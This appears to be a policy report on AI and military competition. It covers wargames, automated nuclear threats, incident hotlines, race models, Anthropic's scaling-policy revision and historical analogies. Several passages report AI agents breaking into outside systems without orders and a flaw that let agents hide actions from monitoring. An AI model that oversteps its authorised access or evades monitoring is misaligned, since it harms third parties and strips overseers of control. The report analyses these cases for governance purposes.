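CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on games from early 2023 that included a comparison group. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a fictional nuclear power called Green State. Its ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State, which also had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group knew how extensively Purple State used AI.

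Purple State's moves followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did. The script began with a crisis. Purple State then launched a limited missile strike on the ally, and finally made large conventional attacks that also hit Green State's satellites and early-warning radars. In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24, which included diplomatic, economic, informational and military measures. Later they chose a military response, picked which part of Purple State's military network to attack and rated the danger of nuclear escalation.

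Most comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. Both groups combined several kinds of pressure and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. But in the last round, players who did not know about Purple State's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning a strong blow to persuade the enemy to stop. CSIS interprets this as an attempt to make up for missing information.

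The result is plausible but could be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups, and if there were no real differences, the chance that at least one would appear significant is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). The groups were also so small that the game could have missed real differences. If 30% of players in one group and 60% in the other were inclined to hit back hard, a game with 14 or 15 players in each group would detect the difference less than half the time. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States.

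The games also tested only the effect of reading an intelligence estimate. No AI system advised the players or fought for them. Because Purple State always escalated, the games could not show whether a milder response would have ended the crisis.

In their discussions, the players raised a problem that the statistics did not capture. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, but feared that Purple State's warning software might classify these as preparations to attack. CSIS thinks this unlikely, because surveillance is common and war is rare, so software trained on past data would treat surveillance as normal. But that depends on which data the software receives. A Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions,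 and that this bias contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983.

Some players also saw that cutting Purple State's communications could backfire, because its software would keep giving advice based on old information. Those who knew about Purple State's AI considered attacking its decision-making systems to slow the crisis. That might work, but it could also cut off the officials who would have to agree to a ceasefire.

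### Nuclear threats that nobody can call off

A government may want a rival to believe that a machine will act without further orders. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then knows that no one else can swerve.

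An automated launch system might work like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Once a leader had switched it on, the rival could no longer count on the leader's fear of retaliation to prevent a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the Soviet Perimeter system was for defence, but that a state could use automation to protect a conquest. It could invade a neighbour and announce that its computers would launch a nuclear weapon if anyone intervened.

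*Delegating Destruction* (2026), like an earlier preprint, reports three surveys in Britain that tested this idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. Some participants read that a human would control the launch, others read that an AI system would launch automatically, and members of parliament (MPs) read both. In every case, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order.

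The table compares the automated threat with the nuclear threat under human control.

| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
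| Estimated chance of launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The first survey stated that a computer would make the final decision. The later ones left this out because a real system might have an override, and the omission made them harder tests. In the first survey, simply mentioning nuclear weapons also lowered support for using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia, from 54% after the vague warning to 45% after an explicit nuclear threat.

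The MPs' answers are puzzling because they put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39% whether or not a machine was in charge, yet fewer of them would defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not reason with the opponent, or thought that voters would forgive them more readily for giving way to a machine. Reading both versions may instead have drawn the MPs' attention to the difference. The study had 117 participants and found a shift of 0.18 on a seven-point scale, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on the finding.

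The experiments also removed an obstacle that a real leader would face, because participants knew from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on. In a real crisis, a leader who claimed to have given up control would have a strong reason to keep a secret off switch, and the rival would know this. If the rival decided the threat was a bluff and intervened, and there was no off switch, both states would suffer the attack that the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

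A threat that works more often can therefore still make nuclear war more likely. These figures are invented to show how.

| Who decides on the launch | Rival gives way | Launch if the rival does not give way | Launch by mistake if the rival gives way | Total chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader | 40% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| A machine | 70% | 90% | 1% | 28% |

Here automation makes the rival much more likely to give way, but it multiplies the chance of nuclear use by about nine. To return that chance to 3%, the rival would have to give way about 98% of the time. The shift among the MPs was only 9 percentage points. If both sides automated their threats, neither could back down.

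A leader might still accept the extra risk to win, especially if he was sure the rival would give way. But in the first survey, explicit nuclear threats made the British public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the harm to the threatening state may come years after the benefits, so a leader who cares mostly about the current crisis may ignore it.

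### Agreements about incidents

Confidence-building measures are agreed practices, such as hotlines and notifications, that lower the chance of misreading a rival. Several proposals apply them to autonomous machines. Horowitz's model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of collisions and near misses between their warships. Captains agreed to keep a safe distance, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to signal what they were about to do. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, but only mildly.

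He proposes a similar agreement on autonomous incidents, under which states would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy. It would work best in peacetime, and states might refuse to share details that reveal what their systems can do or help a rival improve its own. The 1972 agreement largely avoided this problem because it regulated how ships behaved, which both crews could see, rather than their equipment. An agreement that kept drones a fixed distance from the other side's warships could do the same. An equivalent for software agents is harder to think of, because only the owner of a network can see their movements, if anyone can.

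The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI has more members but is less demanding. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes it as voluntary guidelines promoted by the United States and its allies. Under one provision, armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is directly relevant to actions no leader ordered. But China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration. It also covers only armed forces, and the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 belonged to companies.

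Two proposals from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing deal specifically with the United States and China. According to The Straits Times, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which the existing pledges lack.

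A rule about who may start an attack would not have stopped the agent in Australia, because nobody had told it to attack anything. To prevent such cases, states would also have to require developers to test agents on isolated networks and limit what those agents can reach. The rule could still help once an attack had begun. If both governments had promised never to let AI start such an attack, the one whose agent did would have a clearer reason to admit fault and stop the attack.

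Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which letters between the leaders took hours to arrive and Khrushchev broadcast his final offer on the radio to save time.

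But a hotline only works if the other government answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had drifted across the United States. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A hotline may be of little use during an exchange between computers that is over in minutes, but it could still stop the two governments from following an accidental attack with a deliberate one.

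A hotline call also helps only if the rival believes it. Suppose a government ordered 80 of 100 intrusions and the other 20 were accidents. If it claims "accident" for all 20 and also for 60 of the intrusions it ordered, a rival who hears the claim should put the chance that it is true at only 25%. If the government had to hand over records of what the agent did, it might lie in only 5 cases, and the claim would be true 80% of the time. A hotline is therefore more useful if the states also agree on what evidence to share.

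On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios reported that the US government called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them an AI dialogue in its statement. The next exchange was due by November. Before the summit, neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings and Tsinghua proposals, and both were wary of limits that might slow their AI development.

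Governments can use such a channel to share only what they know. If the June intrusion had hit China, the White House would have had nothing to report until OpenAI told it. A law requiring AI companies to notify their own government within a day of discovering a breach would have eliminated most of the 30-day wait while OpenAI checked the facts. But it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. That would have required monitoring the agents more closely while they ran.

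## Competitive pressure to give up safety and moral limits

OpenAI could have monitored its agents more closely from the start, but precautions take time and money that a rival may spend on getting ahead. A developer or government can therefore end up with less safety than it wants. The same pressure can weaken human control over weapons, respect for the law and the protection of civilians whenever these make a company or an armed force less competitive.

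### How competition wears down values

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, begins with the familiar worry that developers in a high-stakes race will cut corners on safety. He argues that the same reasoning applies to any human value that reduces performance, and calls the result "value erosion". His examples of such values in today's economy include privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) adds that Mark Zuckerberg prepared to tell Congress, if anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

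Competition can erode values in two ways. Leaders may deliberately give up a value because they are afraid of losing, or they may keep it, lose, and be replaced by others who gave it up. Dafoe describes the second process in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that once one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or eventually lose their resources to that group.

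A common objection is that people have become richer and freer through centuries of military and economic competition. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after some earlier revolutions, such as the invention of farming. He suggests that industrial countries became freer partly because educated, free workers made them stronger. If he is right, competition protects a value only while that value is useful. Competition might stop favouring liberty if AI replaced most human labour, because governments would then depend less on their citizens. This is speculation, since nobody has seen such an economy.

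### When going fast pays

Suppose two rivals are racing to build an AI system worth 100 to whoever finishes first (the figures are illustrative). If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 5% risk of a disaster that destroys the prize and harms both. If only one goes fast, its chance of winning rises to 80%, but the risk of disaster rises to 15%. If both go fast, their chances are even again and the risk of disaster is 30%.

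If each side loses 50 in a disaster, two careful rivals can each expect 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 50 = 45. A fast side facing a careful one can expect 0.85 × 80 − 0.15 × 50 = 60.5, while the careful side can expect 9.5. If both go fast, each can expect 20. Each side does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast, even though each could expect 45 if both were careful.

| Assumptions | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Best choice |
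|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs 50 | 45 | 60.5 | 9.5 | 20 | Fast |
| Disaster costs 150 | 40 | 45.5 | −5.5 | −10 | The opposite of the rival's choice |
| Disaster costs 300 | 32.5 | 23 | −28 | −55 | Careful |
| Disaster costs 300, and a rival's victory costs 100 | −15 | 6 | −96 | −90 | Fast |
| Disaster costs 50, but the loser still gets 60 | 73.5 | 70.7 | 50.3 | 41 | Careful |

If a disaster would mean a loss of 300, the rivals need no agreement, because each is better off being careful whatever the other does. Both only need to understand how bad a disaster would be. But if each also expects to lose 100 if its rival wins, for example because it would be dominated, both go fast again. If a disaster would mean a loss of 150 instead, each side wants to be the only one going fast, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will never slow down.

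The last row matters because leaders may exaggerate how much they would lose by coming second. AI Frontiers argues that policymakers treat AI as a contest in which the loser gets nothing, unlike earlier arms races. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet its fleet remained a serious threat throughout the First World War. China deters the United States with about a sixth as many nuclear warheads.

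Dafoe estimates how much danger rivals might accept by treating the race as an auction of risk, much as Fearon treats a nuclear crisis. Under standard assumptions, each side bids, on average, a third of what it expects the prize to be worth. If leaders thought winning was worth as much as avoiding a nuclear war, he reasons, they might accept a 33% chance of one. He expects real leaders to do worse. They may be overconfident, or care about winning for its own sake. Each side may also think its own systems are safer than its rival's, and take more risks in response to recklessness it has partly imagined.

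### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a more general model and reaches a surprising conclusion about information. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects a team's chance of winning much more than cutting corners does.

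Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 therefore choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. The table shows the risk from their formulas in several cases.

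| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak will cut precautions to compensate. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, since the leading team can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. With enmity (e) at 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means a 90% risk of disaster. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own (third row).

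The result is about information on who is ahead, and information about the danger itself can have the opposite effect, as when two rivals learn that the harm from a disaster would be 300 rather than 50. The model also leaves out agreements, which usually require each side to check what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs. The model is therefore a reason to be careful about publishing who leads the race, but a poor argument against inspections.

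### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's safety policy is a test case for whether competition weakens a developer's commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped this commitment.

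Anthropic (2026) blamed three combined problems. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. And a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the example of a RAND report that describes the highest standard of protection against hackers as "currently not possible".

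Other statements put more weight on rivals. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, warns that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it says this situation "has not yet arisen".

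The Anthropic employee who led the revision gave a different account in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which says that the main purpose was to fix design flaws and that the lack of regulation was not new. The old rules would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. The employee saw no way to do this without something like a pause, potentially lasting years, and thought that the world would see a pause by one company as a false alarm. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, which thezvi considers oversimplified but not wrong.

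All of these are stated reasons. To show that competition caused the change, we would need to know what Anthropic would have done with the same tests and costs but no rivals close behind. A company may also prefer to blame competition rather than admit that a promise was expensive or badly written. Still, even the employee's account depends partly on rivals, since a pause looked pointless mainly because nobody else would join it. Competition was probably one cause, but unclear tests and impractical safeguards might have led to the change without it. Anthropic also changed a promise about the future, and does not appear to have been in a pause that rivals forced it to end.

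Some commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly about to build such a model before anyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it still believes it has a significant lead. This is close to how the leading team behaves in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If all its competitors can make such a case for their own models, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The policy also says the company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

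### Pauses, a shelved release and calls to slow down

Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year, after their agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, its second pause in three months.

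That pause lasted about a week. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had blocked its models' internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

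These decisions are evidence that competition does not always force developers to press ahead, but they are weaker evidence that a developer would accept a long delay over a danger nobody has yet seen. The pauses were short, they followed public embarrassments, and OpenAI's closest rival was dealing with similar problems. A company that loses control of its agents also risks losing customers and facing legal action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating several AI companies by the autumn.

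On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. The appeal fits the first row of the payoff example, where each side prefers that both be careful but does not want to be careful alone. It may also reflect self-interest, since a slower race would help the leading companies stay ahead. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

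### Human control over weapons

Governments face the same choice when requiring a person's approval slows a weapon down. Dafoe writes that American defence policy long gave priority to keeping a human in the loop. But he quotes Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, as saying that even the policy's supporters admit this is impossible when a response has to be instant. Dafoe also quotes a prediction from a 2016 article that the military superpowers of the next century "will have superior autonomous capabilities, or they will not be superpowers".

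The Pentagon's written policy on autonomous weapons is looser than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, has always required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. An armed force could therefore give up much of its human control without violating the directive.

A more direct sign of competitive pressure came in January 2026, when the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy for military AI. He told his department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. He also called for contracts letting the armed forces use AI models for any lawful purpose. Here a government openly stated the trade that Dafoe describes. The strategy sets priorities but does not show which tests or safeguards officials later skipped.

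The contract terms led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose models the armed forces were already using. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon said that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. On 27 February, three days after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

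In one week, Anthropic relaxed one limit, citing competition as one reason, and kept two others despite serious consequences. Competition between suppliers weakened its bargaining position, because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. But OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, so Anthropic's refusal may have helped preserve them. The dispute is poor evidence that rivalry between states led to the removal of a limit, since Anthropic and the Pentagon mainly argued about who should decide.

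### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use to prevent them from hacking into other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would then check both the monitoring and the internal team's checks, and an independent committee of each company's board would review the results. These controls do not limit how armed forces may use the models.

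Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, that Trump called it "morally binding", and that it does not appear to cover the rest of the industry. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire auditors and form their internal teams by the end of December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee meet by then.

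In the first row of the payoff example, a penalty of more than 15.5 for going fast would make both sides careful. If auditors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to exceed 31. The accord could make violations more likely to be caught if the auditors are competent and free to report what they find. But it sets no penalty beyond damage to a company's reputation, and it doesn't bind developers in other countries.

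### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" that would soon leave their country behind. President Eisenhower doubted this. U-2 spy flights, which he kept secret, had found no large deployment of missiles, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

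Fear of a missile gap encouraged the United States to hurry, even though it was ahead of the Soviet Union all along. The air force put its first long-range Atlas missiles on alert in 1959 while it was still dealing with test failures, and Washington offered shorter-range missiles to allies close to the Soviet Union. In June 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for long-range missiles. After studying new satellite photographs, it reduced the estimate in September to between 10 and 25, which was probably still too high.

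Here, better information would have weakened the case for a race. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that knows it has a large lead can be careful without falling behind. Their warning about information applies on average across many possible races, including close ones. But Kennedy's government kept building after it learned the truth, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Political promises and military budgets kept the programme going after the original reason for it had gone.

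AI Frontiers writes that the imaginary missile gap contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, and correcting it publicly probably did too. In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly described how far ahead the United States was, which frightened the Soviet Union. The next year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his country's weakness.

### American submarines in 1941

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first bringing its passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Many states reaffirmed this rule in 1936. The United States had strong reasons to support it, since German submarine attacks on shipping had helped draw the country into the First World War. Yet within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Navy ordered its commanders to "execute against Japan unrestricted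 air and submarine warfare".

The historian Joel Holwitt found in *"Execute Against Japan"* (2009) that naval officers had been preparing for this policy for months, with little involvement from civilian leaders, so revenge alone does not explain the order. The rule made submarines almost useless against trade, because a submarine that surfaced to stop a ship gave up its main protection and had no room for the ship's crew. Germany had already broken the rule in the Atlantic. Japan depended on imports by sea and could do much less damage to American trade in return.

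American submarines sank about 1,100 merchant ships, more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost. Their crews also unknowingly sank ships carrying Allied prisoners of war, thousands of whom died. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the submarine rules but did not base his sentence on this, partly because the American navy had fought the same way.

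### Gas in the Second World War

Using chemical weapons was also illegal under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and the main armies in Europe had large stocks of them. This limit held on the battlefield. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps, so its leaders' moral feelings cannot explain the restraint.

Fear of retaliation explains part of the restraint. Churchill warned in 1942 that Britain would drop gas on German cities if Germany used it against Soviet troops, and Roosevelt made a similar threat in 1943. Gas was also less useful than torpedoes. It slowed an attacking army, its effects depended on the weather, and the German army relied on huge numbers of horses that were hard to protect. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to consider using gas, they advised against it, partly because it would have hindered the Allied advance. The limit failed where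 the victims could not retaliate with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China.

Ignorance also helped prevent gas warfare. Germany had developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier than the gases of the First World War, and the Allies had none. But Otto Ambros, a German chemist, reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. If Hitler had known that only Germany had nerve agents, he would have had less reason to hold back. Better information could thus have made gas warfare more likely, even though it could also have calmed the missile race.

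Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" is a simple rule that both sides can recognise without negotiating, whereas a rule allowing some gas would raise questions about how much and where. Jeffrey Legro, who compared submarine warfare, the bombing of cities and gas in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), thinks that military culture mattered more than the law or the balance of forces in deciding whether states held back. Armed forces that saw gas as alien to their way of fighting had not prepared to use it well.

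Both cases suggest that a limit on AI is likely to fail if obeying it makes a weapon nearly useless. A rule that a person must approve every shot by a ship's defences against incoming missiles would resemble the submarine rule, because the ship might sink while the crew was deciding. A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch is closer to the ban on gas, because it is simple and a state whose weapons would survive an attack gives up little by obeying it. However, it is harder to check than the gas ban, because a rival cannot easily see whether software made a decision, whereas armies could tell when an enemy had used gas.

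### Whether competition rewards reliability

Competition can also favour careful developers, because a system that fails in battle, hits its own side or is hacked by the enemy is a poor weapon. Horowitz similarly noted that armed forces test their equipment rigorously because they want it to work. In the payoff example, suppose fast development made systems so unreliable that a fast side beat a careful one only 60% of the time, instead of 80%. Against a careful rival, going fast would then be worth 43.5 and being careful 45. Against a fast rival, going fast would be worth 20 and being careful 26.5. Both sides would therefore choose to be careful, even without an agreement.

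Developers can compete on safety too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that some companies later introduced similar filters against biological weapons. It calls this a "race to the top". The timing is consistent with Anthropic's influence, but public pressure and the prospect of regulation could also explain the companies' decisions. Dafoe gives the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of commercial pressure creating excessive risk, but he also cites a study that praises the aviation industry's safety institutions. Airlines have common rules and published crash investigations, which rival armed forces lack.

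Competition rewards reliability only if buyers can see it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Uber engineers who switched off an emergency brake because false stops were obvious, while the risk of a rare fatal crash was not. A military AI system could likewise seem reliable through years of peace even if it is not.

Feedback can be slow even in war. The American navy had barely tested its main submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, with live warheads before 1941, partly because torpedoes were expensive. Many ran too deep, exploded early or hit a ship without exploding. Submarine captains complained from the first weeks of the war, but the officials responsible for the torpedo often blamed the crews, and the navy took until late 1943 to fix the main faults.

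Making a weapon more reliable also mainly benefits its owner. Better testing should reduce accidental strikes on friendly troops, and often on civilians, but it does not help people the owner has decided not to protect. Once the torpedoes worked, American submarines sank far more merchant ships and killed far more of the sailors the old rule had been meant to save.
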